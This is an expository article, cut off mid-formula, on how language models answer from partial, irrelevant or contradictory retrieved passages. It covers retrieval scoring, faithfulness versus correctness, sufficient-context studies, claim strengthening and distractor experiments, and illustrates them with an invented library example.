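# How language models answer from partial, irrelevant or contradictory retrieved passages

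## How retrieval-augmented generation works and what counts as support

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of text for passages useful for answering a question, and a language model then writes an answer from them. Without the search, the model can use only what it learned in training, which research papers call parametric knowledge. That knowledge stops at the end of training and normally includes nothing from a company's private contracts or a hospital's records. Retrieval supplies such text when a question is asked, and it lets the user look up the passage behind an answer. Lewis, Perez and colleagues named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), where they joined a trained search component over Wikipedia to a model that writes text.

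The trouble starts when the passages are poor. They may cover half of the question, concern something else, or disagree with each other, and the model often writes a smooth answer all the same. An invented example shows how. A user asks: "When did the Alder Street library reopen, and does it open on Sundays?" The search returns four passages:

- Passage A, a council notice: "The Alder Street library closed for repairs in March 2024."
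- Passage B, a news item: "The library on Alder Road reopened in June 2024 and now opens on Sundays from noon."
- Passage C, a local newspaper: "The Alder Street library reopened in September 2024."
- Passage D, a council newsletter: "The Alder Street library reopened in November 2024."

### From the question to the prompt

The search component, or retriever, does most of its work before anyone asks anything. It cuts the documents into short passages, and an encoder (a small language model) turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Training places texts with related meanings near each other. When the question arrives, the encoder turns it into a vector $q$ as well, and the retriever scores each passage vector $d$ by a measure of closeness such as the cosine of the angle between them:

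$$\text{score}(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{|q|\,|d|}$$

Older retrievers instead count shared words, giving rare words more weight. Either way, the system uses similarity to the question as an estimate of relevance, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing*. Their basic algorithm retrieves the $k$ highest-scoring passages, builds a prompt from those passages and the question, and calls the language model with that prompt. Because $k$ is a setting, a retriever set to return four passages returns the four closest ones, even if nothing in the collection answers the question.

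Similarity is a reasonable first guess at whether a passage helps answer a question, but it doesn't guarantee that the passage does. Passage B contains "library", "Alder", "reopened" and "Sundays", so it could easily score highest of the four even though it is about the wrong building. The encoder compressed that passage into a vector before the question existed, so it couldn't compare "Road" with "Street". *SlimRAG* (2025) illustrates the same weakness with the question "What is the gender of this waiter?" The words "waiter" and "waitress" are closest together, while "male", which would help, is further away.

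Numbers and dates cause similar mistakes. *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example that asks which supplier had deliveries more than two weeks overdue in the third quarter of 2023. The table with the answer scores 0.88, but a table for the wrong period scores 0.89 because its entry of 14 days is close in meaning to "two weeks". The scores don't measure what Tian and colleagues call answerability, which is whether a source contains enough information to answer the question, and a passage can be on topic without containing enough.

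Scoring passages one at a time also ignores how they affect each other. *Beyond Relevance* (2026), a tutorial on retrieval for language models, notes that a passage's usefulness may depend on which other passages are present. For example, Passage C looks like a complete answer to the first half of the library question until one also reads Passage D.

Many systems add steps to this basic design. A reranker processes the question together with each of the top passages and reorders them, which takes longer but gives a more accurate ranking. In agent-based RAG, the system decides when to search and in which collection. These additions change which passages reach the prompt, but not how the model writes its answer from them.

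### Writing one token at a time

The language model that writes the answer, the generator, produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given everything in front of it: the question, the passages, and the answer so far. Write $q$ for the question, $R(q)$ for the retrieved passages and $x_{<i}$ for the tokens already written. The probability of a whole answer is then a product of such steps:

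$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid R(q),\, q,\, x_{<i})$$

Greedy decoding, the simplest rule for choosing the next token, takes the most probable one each time. Other rules draw a token at random in proportion to its probability.

The passages appear in this formula only to the right of the bar, where they shift the probabilities, often strongly. But no term tests whether the finished sentence follows from a passage, and no step later removes a sentence that does not. As a result, according to Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) in *Grounded Decoding*, the model may fall back on its memory, blend inconsistent passages, or write connecting statements that no passage supports.

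Suppose the answer so far reads "The Alder Street library reopened in", and the model gives "September" a probability of 0.48 and "November" 0.37, with the rest spread over other tokens (the figures are invented). These probabilities reflect the disagreement between the newspaper and the newsletter. Greedy decoding picks "September", and the text then shows no sign of the disagreement. Sampling at these probabilities would produce "November" in about 37 of 100 runs, stated just as confidently. Whichever month is chosen becomes part of $x_{<i}$, and the model generates the rest of the answer to follow from it.

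The words the model has already written matter as much. After "reopened in", almost every natural continuation is a date. The model could have started with "The sources disagree about the month", but five tokens into its answer it is very unlikely to write that sentence. Many generators do write such a sentence when it is a probable continuation, which depends on the model's training and the instructions in the prompt.

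### Supported, contradicted and unsupported claims

Judging an answer means splitting it into claims and comparing each one with the passages. The passages support a claim if, read fairly, they entail it, meaning that the claim must be true if the passages are. They contradict a claim if they entail that it is false. They leave many claims open. For example, Passage A supports the claim that the library closed in the first half of 2024, contradicts the claim that the library stayed open all that year, and leaves open whether the roof was leaking.

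"Unsupported" covers every claim that the passages do not entail, including those they contradict. In *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jenkins and Cardei (2026) instead distinguish refuted claims from "ungrounded" ones, which may be true but have no support in the passages.

"Read fairly" needs a careful definition because nearly every paraphrase relies on something outside the passage. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) allows knowledge of the language and treats all other knowledge as external. In one of its examples, a document states that the golfer Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963, and a model's summary describes this as a win at the Masters Tournament. The summary is correct, but it follows from the document only if the reader knows that Masters winners receive a green jacket.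 The paper puts such claims in a separate class because careful annotators will disagree about whether to accept them, though under the strict definition they are unsupported.

An answer's score also depends on how much text counts as one claim. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, the documentation for an automatic claim checker, treats each sentence as one claim and requires the passages to entail all of it. A sentence that names Google's founders correctly but gives 1975 as the founding year therefore fails as a whole. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a benchmark of answers about places, divides sentences into smaller claims. It counts three in "the area is dense, with 8,440 residents and excellent transit". Smaller claims allow credit for the correct part of a sentence, so the same answer can earn different scores under the two schemes.

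The definition breaks down when passages conflict, because in classical logic a contradiction entails every claim. Testing a claim against each passage separately avoids this problem. Jenkins and Cardei give the example of a claim that fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases had been confirmed on 10 February 2020. One revision of a Wikipedia paragraph supports the claim by giving 40,625 cases, and another refutes it by giving 40,627. In the library example, Passage C supports "It reopened in September" and Passage D contradicts it. Together, the passages can reasonably be said to entail only that the newspaper gives September and the newsletter gives November.

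### Faithful answers and correct answers

An answer is faithful to the extent that the retrieved passages support its claims, and correct if those claims are true. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, stress that an answer can be one without the other. Suppose the only retrieved passage misprints the Eiffel Tower's opening year as 1899. An answer that repeats this date is faithful but incorrect. The passage doesn't support the actual year, 1889, so an answer that gives it is unfaithful even though it is correct.

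| | True in the world | False in the world |
|---|---|---|
| **The passage supports it** | "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris." | "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899." |
| **The passage does not support it** | "Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower." | "The tower went up for the 1900 Olympic Games." |

The generator copied the claim about 1899 accurately from a source that was wrong, so the claim is faithful but false. The claim about Eiffel's company is true but unsupported, and presumably came from the model's memory.

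Researchers disagree about whether a claim that is true but unsupported by the retrieved passages counts as an error. Some use "hallucination" for any unsupported claim, and others only for false ones. Fadeeva and colleagues take the second view, and argue that catching false claims matters more than catching claims that are unfaithful to the passages. That is sensible for public facts, which someone can look up elsewhere, but less convincing for a private contract or a patient's notes. There, the retrieved text may be the only available check, and without another source a reader cannot tell which unsupported claims are true.

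Maximising either faithfulness or correctness does not ensure the other. Always trusting the passages raises faithfulness but, as *When Context Misleads* (2026) observes, reduces correctness when the passages mislead. Discounting them fails users who want to know what a particular document contains. The two scores can also differ for a whole answer. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question-answering agents for businesses, notes that a response may contain the expected answer along with unsupported claims. A response may also be faithful but count as incorrect, for instance when it reports that evidence is missing for an answerable question.

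Some papers define "faithful" more strictly. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the cited document supports the statement and also helped to cause it. A model asked for the capital of Germany may produce "Berlin" from memory and then attach a document that agrees. The document supports the claim, but the citation misrepresents where the claim came from. Support in the sense of entailment depends only on the text of the answer and the passages, so a reader can check it without looking inside the model.

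### The library answer, link by link

Here is a smooth answer, also invented, to the library question: "The Alder Street library closed for repairs in March 2024. Once the repairs were complete, it partly reopened in September, with a full reopening in November, and it now opens on Sundays from noon."

| Words in the answer | What the passages contain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "closed for repairs in March 2024" | Passage A gives exactly this | Supported |
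| "Once the repairs were complete" | No passage reports the end of the repairs | Unsupported connecting phrase |
| "partly reopened in September" | Passage C gives September, with no "partly" | Unsupported link |
| "a full reopening in November" | Passage D gives November, with no earlier stage | Unsupported link |
| "now opens on Sundays from noon" | Passage B gives these hours for Alder Road | Unsupported transfer from another library |

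The phrase about the repairs is the least serious of these, and many readers would accept it, though libraries do sometimes reopen before building work is finished. The two-stage reopening is more serious because it turns a disagreement between sources into a story in which both are right. The story might be true, but the sources don't support it. The Sunday hours could lead someone to visit when the library is closed.

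Every month and opening time in the answer appears somewhere in the passages, but the model added the relations between these details. A reader who skims the passages for "September", "November" and "Sundays" will find all three and may well be satisfied.

A faithful answer is less tidy: "A newspaper gives September 2024 for the reopening and a council newsletter gives November 2024. None of the passages gives Sunday hours for Alder Street." In the second sentence, the model tells the user that the passages do not settle the part of the question about Sunday hours. This is withholding, which papers call abstention.

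### Four conditions of the evidence

A set of passages provides sufficient context when it contains enough information to answer the question definitively. The library passages are insufficient in more than one way.

Evidence is partial when it answers only part of a question. If the retriever had returned only Passages A and C, they would establish the month of reopening but not the Sunday hours.

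Retrieved passages can also be off-topic. An irrelevant passage, such as a recipe for plum jam, contains nothing useful for answering the question. A near miss, such as Passage B, is a true passage about a different entity, time or place from the one the user asked about. A model is more likely to mistake a near miss for support because its details closely match the question.

Passages C and D contradict each other. Either one alone would be enough to answer the question, but when both are retrieved, the month is uncertain unless something else, such as a later correction, shows which one is wrong.

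The remaining condition is a conflict between a passage and the model's memory. Suppose that before the repairs began, the council announced a reopening in July 2024, and the model's training text included the announcement. Without any passages, the model answers "July", but Passage C gives September. The prompt doesn't show this conflict, and a model trained on other text might not have it. To find it, a researcher first has to ask the model the question without passages and record the answer.

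## Passages that answer only part of the question

When the passages give the month the library reopened but not its Sunday hours, models often write something about Sundays anyway. They can do this in at least four ways, and an instruction that prevents one may do little to prevent another.

### Four ways to close a gap

When the retrieved passages answer only part of a question, the model may fill in the rest from memory. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question asking which role the star of the film *Claudine's Return* played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The retrieved text lists actresses but not their roles in the series, so a model that names the role is either recalling it from training or guessing.

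The model may also infer the missing fact from a related one. If a passage gives New York as the birthplace of Bob's mother, the model may conclude that Bob was born there too. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) includes a question about British visas designed to invite a similar error. The reference material states that the applicant must pay a health surcharge, but not what the surcharge covers. A model could easily add that the applicant's healthcare will be free, which the material doesn't support.

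Strengthening, where the answer makes a firmer claim than the passage, is harder to spot because the passage does address the question. One of Mohammadi's models had material stating that "many job sites prohibit bots" but answered with a flat "no", as if the material had said "all".

Finally, the model may join two passages through a link that neither contains. Joren and colleagues describe a question about who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. According to the retrieved text, *Mickey's Safari* is a video game and Walt Disney voices Mickey Mouse in cartoons. No passage places the game in the Mickey Mouse series. Most readers would supply that link, but the same kind of inference produced the two-stage reopening in the library answer.

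A model can often legitimately combine passages to answer a question. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, use the question "When was Parasite's director born?" One passage names Bong Joon-ho as the director, another gives Bong's birth year as 1969, and the shared name connects them. If the second passage is replaced with one about an award the film won in 2019, both passages still concern *Parasite*, but they no longer contain the answer. For this reason, *SURE-RAG* (2026), a method for checking evidence, treats sufficiency as a property of the whole set of passages.

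An answer's wording rarely shows whether the model relied on memory or on the retrieved passages. "Your healthcare will be free" could come from memory or from the fact about the surcharge. To tell which, a researcher has to change the passages while keeping the question fixed, or set a task in which no information is missing.

### Sufficient context

Joren and colleagues' paper appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and later studies have largely adopted its terms. In its definition, a set of passages is sufficient for a question if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the passages. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a location for a question about a birthplace. It need not be true, so a passage that gives the wrong opening year for the Eiffel Tower is still sufficient for the question of when the tower opened.

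An entailment test needs an answer to check, but a system can assess sufficiency before writing one because sufficiency depends only on the question and the passages. A relevant passage can still be insufficient. In the blog post *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, Rashtchian and Juan (2025), who co-wrote the paper, give the example of a passage that explains what a 404 error means but doesn't name the laboratory whose room 404 supposedly gave the error its name.

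The definition allows a model to combine facts over up to four steps if the text contains the links between them. Ambiguity also counts against a passage. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille would settle that the country is France.

To apply the definition at scale, Joren and colleagues built an automatic rater by giving Gemini 1.5 Pro instructions and one worked example. They tested it on 115 human-labelled cases chosen for their difficulty, in which the passages often contained a name from the question without answering it. The rater agreed with the human labels 93% of the time, compared with 81% for checking whether the known answer appeared in the text.

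They then ran the rater on three standard question sets. It found sufficient context for 77.4% of the questions in FreshQA, a set of time-sensitive questions with hand-picked web pages. The figure was only 44.6% for Musique, where each question requires combining several facts, even though the dataset supplies the passages. Much of what looks like poor reading by the model in such benchmarks may therefore be due to missing evidence.

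Joren and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Gemma 2 27B, all models of mid-2024. They prompted each model to answer only from the search results and used another model to mark the answers as correct, wrong or withheld. With sufficient context, the three larger models answered 67% to 89% of questions correctly, depending on the model and dataset. With insufficient context, they often answered anyway. The models also withheld answers less often overall when they were given passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet withheld an answer on 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context may raise a model's confidence.

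Rashtchian and Juan also report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly when given no passages and 66.1% when given insufficient ones. Some of this rise could come from a difference in the questions rather than from the passages. The paper's charts show the no-passage results for a complete dataset and divide only the with-passage results by sufficiency. The 10.2% therefore seems to cover all the questions, and the 66.1% only those whose passages were insufficient, which may well be harder.

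### Correct answers without support

Joren and colleagues were most surprised by how often models answered correctly without sufficient context. They summarize the rate as 35–62%, which describes the larger models. In the detailed results, the larger models' rates run from 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on FreshQA to 61% for GPT-4o on Musique, while Gemma's were 7% on FreshQA, 10% on Musique and 38% on HotpotQA, the third question set.

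Joren and colleagues think the model's memory accounts for most of these answers. It can't account for all of them, because many remained after they removed the questions that a model could answer without passages. In some of those cases, the passage and the model's memory each supplied part of the answer. The *Claudine's Return* question is an example if the model's memory includes the actress's television roles but the model needs the passage to identify who was in the film. In other cases, the model guessed correctly. A guess on a yes-or-no question has even odds of being right, and a question about which of two bands has more members isn't much harder. The model may also have picked the right reading of an ambiguous question, and sometimes the rater had mislabelled the passages.

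Except where raters made mistakes, these answers are correct but unsupported, and a test that checks only the final answer counts them as correct.

The 35–62% range also depends heavily on the questions. On the 52 hand-labelled cases with insufficient context, mostly from other datasets, the five models tested were right only 8% to 23% of the time. They declined to answer in 50% to 73% of cases and were wrong in 15% to 40%. Part of the difference may come from better labels and part from the questions, since HotpotQA contains many that a model can answer by guessing or from its training.

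### How the evidence falls short

Sufficient context is a yes-or-no property, but a passage can fall short by a little or a lot. Zhang and Wu's Evidence Sufficiency Benchmark (2026) grades evidence on five levels. According to Mohammadi, one level is partial support from which a reader can still infer the answer, and Zhang and Wu found that models answer too readily when the evidence conflicts. A 2026 competition on multi-turn question answering also had a separate class for partially answerable questions, which made up only 47 of the 507 test questions. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), one team's account of its entry, describes these questions as difficult because a system must give the available information while acknowledging the gaps.

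A passage that gives the answer too broadly is a common kind of partial evidence. *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) gives the example of a question about which disease the drug lovastatin treats. The reference answer is familial hyperlipidemia, a specific inherited condition, but the passage mentions only hyperlipidemia, the broader category. The passage is accurate and rules out nearly every other disease, but it doesn't specify which type of hyperlipidemia is meant.

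One experiment tested how models respond to passages that name a disease's family but not the disease itself. It used 130 multiple-choice questions whose passages originally named the exact disease, and edited each passage in two ways. One version replaced the disease with the name of its family, and the other deleted every sentence that mentioned the disease. The questions and options, which included "not enough information", stayed the same. Across three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the models withheld an answer 17.4 percentage points less often when the passage kept the family name than when the sentences were deleted, and they answered wrongly 5.1 points more often. The models' memory was the same in both conditions, so the family name must have caused the difference by leading them to infer an answer from a related fact.

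The models' guesses were confident but often wrong. Of the answers they gave, 84–95% were right when the passages named the exact disease, compared with 45–59% when the passages named only its family. The passage for the drug moxifloxacin mentioned only pneumonia, but all five models tested picked a specific bacterial pneumonia. The drop in withholding was largest for small families, at about 17 or 18 points for families of up to 20 diseases. For larger families it was 6.5 points, which is within the range of chance. The same editing experiment with questions about which species eat, infect or pollinate which others gave an effect of 27.7 points, larger than for either group of disease families.

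Multiple choice probably exaggerates the problem because the options include no broad category. When Rayeed and colleagues asked 120 questions without options, no model produced the exact disease from a coarse passage, and between 17.5% and 45.0% of answers gave the disease family instead. The passage supports a broad answer such as "It treats pneumonia", though that answer may disappoint the user.

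### Scoring each part separately

These studies assign one verdict to each question, which doesn't suit cases where a user asks three things and the retrieved passages cover only two. The right response then is to answer those two parts and decline to answer the third. Mohammadi, an independent researcher, scored the parts separately in a small study in November 2026.

The test has five scenarios, drawn from British immigration, international education and software tools, each with a three-part question. In the health scenario, the user asks whether they must pay the surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether their family is covered. Mohammadi wrote six packages of reference material per scenario: one for each part alone, one for the first two parts, one for the first and last, and one for all three. Across the resulting 30 cases, the material covers 50 parts of the questions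 and leaves 40 uncovered.

Mohammadi also tried to set an inference trap in the partial packages. In the health scenario, the package with a gap in the middle states that the applicant pays the surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement to the National Health Service as the main visa holder, but it never describes that entitlement. A model that answers "healthcare is free for all of you" has inferred the missing description from those two facts.

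A judge model gave each part one of six verdicts. The answers below are invented, and they all respond to that package.

| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Covered, and answered only from the material | "Yes, you must pay the surcharge." |
| Answer plus claim | Covered and answered, with an unsupported claim added | "Yes, and you pay it online." |
| Correct withholding | Not covered, and no claim made | "My material doesn't explain what the payment buys." |
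| Unsupported claim | Not covered, but a claim made | "Healthcare is then free." |
| Unnecessary withholding | Covered, but not answered | "I can't tell whether your family is covered." |
| Refusal | Declined on safety or policy grounds | "I can't advise on immigration." |

Under these rules, an added claim counts even if it is true or hedged. For example, "I don't know, but it usually depends on your visa" still contains a claim. An answer may say nothing about a part of the question that the passages don't cover. Refusals get a separate verdict because otherwise a model that refused often would look careful.

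Mohammadi tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, five times on each case. With a basic prompt that introduced the model as an advisory assistant and supplied the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the parts that the material didn't cover, and Llama on 90%. Both also added claims to about a quarter of the covered parts. Mohammadi then added an instruction to answer only from the material and to tell the user about any part it didn't cover. Unsupported claims on uncovered parts fell to 0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 6% for Llama, but Llama then withheld an answer on 7% of the covered parts.

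The high default rates mostly show what these models do without instructions on how to use the material, and they can hold back if asked.

Similar instructions have worked much less well in other tests. Chen and colleagues told 12 open models, of 135 million to 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. Depending on the model, they still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of 300 questions with insufficient evidence, and declined to answer up to 29.7% of 300 questions with sufficient evidence. Model size doesn't explain the difference from Mohammadi's results, because models about as large as Llama 3.1 8B answered more than 60% of the questions with insufficient evidence.

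The evidence itself is a more likely reason. Mohammadi's material either covers a part of the question or leaves it out entirely. Chen and colleagues' test includes passages swapped for related ones and questions that people wrote to look answerable from a passage. Their models also had to either answer the whole question or withhold an answer. Rayeed and colleagues saw similar trouble with passages that named only a broad category of disease. Telling models not to answer from a broad category raised withholding by 15.2 points on these passages, but also by 9.1 points on passages that named the exact disease. The instruction made the models more cautious without making them much better at recognising the gap.

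### Strengthening

After Mohammadi's instruction, the models rarely added new facts. Most of the remaining errors overstated claims in the material. For example, "Most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5", and "A lawful basis, such as consent or a contract" became "you need explicit consent". An applicant with a score of 6.0 who read the first answer might give up on a programme that would have accepted them. Yes-or-no questions seem to encourage this kind of error, because a one-word answer can't include the qualifier.

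An instruction to stay within the material may do little here, since the model can treat "the score needed is 6.5" as coming from the material. Judges have trouble with it too. Claude Haiku 4.5 served as the original judge, and Mohammadi later had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, score the same answers:

| Answers from | Unsupported claims on uncovered parts: Haiku as judge | Sonnet as judge | Added claims on covered parts: Haiku as judge | Sonnet as judge |
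|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, basic prompt | 71% | 85% | 25% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, basic prompt | 90% | 93% | 26% | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with instruction | 0% | 2% | 2% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with instruction | 6% | 9% | 8% | 19% |

The judges' scores nearly match on uncovered parts of the question, which the instruction stops models from answering. The scores differ on how many covered parts contain an extra claim. By the stronger judge's count, the instructed models added a claim to roughly one covered part in six (Claude Haiku 4.5) or one in five (Llama), so the first judge's near-perfect scores were too high.

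Which model scored higher depended on the judge. On the basic prompt, the Haiku judge scored 54% of Claude Haiku 4.5's parts as handled correctly and 44% of Llama's. With the Sonnet judge, the figures were 30% and 32%, a difference well within chance. A model judging its own answers may favour them, but the Haiku judge was also lenient towards Llama, and the data can't separate self-preference from general leniency.

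Mohammadi's own labels are not fully reliable either. In a blind check of 30 parts from the instructed runs, Mohammadi agreed with the Haiku judge on 20 and with the Sonnet judge on 22. Rereading the disagreements with the Haiku judge, Mohammadi found three strengthened answers that the judge had missed and three fair paraphrases that Mohammadi had wrongly marked as strengthened. RAGAS, a standard automatic faithfulness score, was not useful here because it counts "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement. It scored all 20 answers Mohammadi tested below perfect, including five that Mohammadi considered clean.

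This is a pilot, as Mohammadi says. One person wrote the 30 cases, the scoring rules and the hand labels. The study tested two small models, and both judges come from Anthropic. The instruction's effect is large enough to leave little doubt that it is real for clean gaps, but the 17% and 19% figures are much less certain.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of strengthening alone, with more capable models. The models rewrote single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. This task involves no question and no missing passage, so any change in certainty comes from the model. One radiologist had offered chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for something on a chest image, and Qwen3 8B's paraphrase presented the disease as the cause.

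A judge model, GPT-5.4-mini, compared each original with its rewrite without knowing which was which. People disagree a good deal about such comparisons, but on 240 pairs the judge matched the average human verdict better than a typical annotator did. These are the results for the largest model tested from each of three companies:

| Model | Science sentence as news: more certain | Less certain | Radiology sentence paraphrased: more certain | Less certain |
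|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

All three models strengthened about one radiology sentence in six and weakened far fewer. The news results are less clear. GPT-5.4 weakened claims twice as often as it strengthened them, and journalists tend to prefer firm statements anyway. However, human-written news versions of the same findings changed the certainty in only 23.9% of cases. Another test used 500 whole abstracts, which are closer to the long answers that RAG systems write. In that test, five mostly smaller models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. Belem and colleagues haven't yet fully checked the scoring method for this test against human judgment.

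Telling models to preserve the meaning, add nothing and keep the original certainty reduced altered paraphrases from 50.6% to 40.1%. Strengthening and weakening then became about equally common, so the errors balanced out on average, but many individual sentences were still wrong. Belem and colleagues also found no meaningful correlation between a model's agreement with a claim and its tendency to strengthen it, which suggests that strengthening doesn't simply come from what the model learned in training.

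None of the part-by-part results covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may well handle Mohammadi's clean gaps perfectly, as Claude Haiku 4.5 nearly did. There is less reason to expect that strengthening has gone away, because in the radiology results each company's larger models were not consistently better at avoiding it than its smaller ones.

### When filling a gap helps the user

Someone planning a trip to the library may prefer a probable answer about Sundays to none. Joren and colleagues' results partly support answering in such cases, since a system that withheld an answer whenever the context was insufficient would lose many correct ones. They instead decide when to answer by combining the sufficiency of the context with the model's confidence, a method called selective generation. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a test of how models use retrieved text, also found that some models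 withheld answers even when a valid one was possible.

Mohammadi replies that readers cannot tell which sentences came from the source. On this view, an answer that gets the covered parts right and quietly adds something is worse for them than one that plainly fills a gap. This seems right insofar as people check a sentence or two and trust the rest. The odds of a correct answer also matter. On Joren and colleagues' hand-labelled cases with insufficient context, four of the five models gave more wrong answers than correct ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro was wrong on 40.4% and right on 9.6%. Only GPT-4o was right more often than wrong, at 23.1% against 15.4%.

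A model could also fill the gap openly by saying, "The passages don't give Sunday hours. Many libraries close on Sundays, so check before you go." Mohammadi's rules would still count the remark about other libraries as an unsupported claim, which makes sense when measuring faithfulness. But this answer is much more useful to the user than an unmarked guess. *Partial Evidence Bench* (2026), which tests agents that may see only some of an organisation's documents, similarly treats a partial answer as useful only if it makes the missing evidence explicit enough for a reviewer to interpret the result. Labelling the unsupported sentence shows the reader what to check, but doesn't make the sentence more accurate. In immigration or admissions, a figure from the model's training may be out of date or wrong for the particular applicant.

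## Passages that are off-topic or describe a different case

When the prompt lacks the fact needed to answer a question, it often contains a similar one. In the library example, the Sunday hours in the answer came from Passage B, which was accurate but described a different building.

### From random text to near misses

Text that doesn't answer a question can still look like an answer to it. These invented examples all accompany the question of whether the Alder Street library opens on Sundays:

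| Text in the prompt | Example | What it shares with the question |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | "lantern seven oblique carpet" | Nothing |
| Irrelevant prose | A recipe for plum jam | Nothing beyond ordinary English |
| Related prose | An article on why libraries cut their weekend hours | The topic |
| Near miss | "The library on Alder Road now opens on Sundays from noon" | The topic, most of the name and the kind of answer wanted |

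Papers categorize these passages differently. *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) uses "distracting" for any high-ranking passage that doesn't contain the answer, which includes both passages on a related topic and passages about a similar but different case. Its example is a question about the colour of Napoleon's horse and a passage about the colour of his wife Joséphine's horse.

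A passage about a different case sometimes helps by showing the model what kind of answer to give. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B continued a sentence about the language people speak in Argentina with "love" or "football". When a sentence about people in Russia speaking Russian came first, its top choices included "Spanish". Such a passage causes errors when the model also copies the specific answer, which here would be "Russian".

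### One irrelevant sentence

An early experiment involved no retrieval and used arithmetic problems that contained everything needed to solve them. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 school maths problems. One problem asks for Jessica's age, given that she is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years. The added sentence compares Jessica's age twenty years ago with that of Claire's father, which does not change the answer of 24.

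OpenAI's Codex model, reasoning step by step, solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. In one problem, a woman buys soap every two months and her neighbour buys shampoo every ten months. With one style of prompt, the model calculated the cost as if the woman bought soap every ten months, much as the library answer gave one building's Sunday hours for another.

Added sentences did more harm the more closely they were related to the problem. Accuracy was 80.7% with an off-topic sentence and 63.1% with one on the same topic. Sentences that mentioned a character's relative or neighbour did more harm than sentences about strangers. Telling the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" raised overall accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%, and taking the majority answer from 20 attempts raised it to 88.1%. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang,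 Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a more tightly controlled set of problems and confirmed that irrelevant text affects both the steps a model chooses and its arithmetic.

### Random documents that seemed to help

Cuconasu and colleagues gave models real Google queries, each with a gold passage from Wikipedia, and put other passages in front of it. Llama 2 7B answered 56.4% correctly with the gold passage alone. One distracting passage cut this to 42.8%, and 18 cut it to 37.8%. One random Wikipedia passage lowered accuracy to 48.6%, but 14 raised it to 58.6%, which surprised the researchers.

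The gains were larger in a more realistic test, where a retriever chose the passages and the gold one might be missing. In that test, adding random passages improved accuracy by up to 35% in relative terms. Reddit posts and strings of random words also helped. The paper suggests that extra text may stop the model's attention from narrowing onto too few tokens, but does not confirm this explanation.

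Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced the original results, read the wrong answers, and found a more ordinary cause in the experimental setup. The original prompt contained instructions to answer in at most five tokens and to output a code if no document held the answer. It also lacked the chat format that some of the models expected, and the program cut off every output after 15 tokens. Under these conditions, Llama 3 8B scored 14.6% with the gold passage alone, and 73.6% of its outputs were placeholders such as a row of underscores. Such failures became rarer as random documents were added to the prompt, and with 12 random documents the score was 68.7%.

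Mazuryk and colleagues then used the chat format, removed the two instructions and allowed 100 tokens. Llama 3 scored 87.0% with the gold passage alone and 85.1% with 14 random passages added. Adding random passages lowered the scores of all five models in this test by 0.2 to 2.6 points. Under a differently worded prompt, Qwen2.5 7B gained 2.2 points, but the other four models lost accuracy or barely changed. Random passages therefore look nearly harmless, but there is little reason to add them on purpose.

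Distracting passages lowered accuracy again when Mazuryk and colleagues repeated that part of the experiment, but they used the improved prompts only with random passages. Some of the 14-point drop from a single distractor may therefore come from the same awkward prompt, and newer experiments show smaller drops.

### How distracting a passage is

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, replaced the division into random and distracting passages with a score. They take a question $q$ and a passage $p$ that doesn't contain the answer. The prompt tells the model to answer from the passage, or to output NO-RESPONSE if the passage has no answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model fails to withhold:

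$$\text{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

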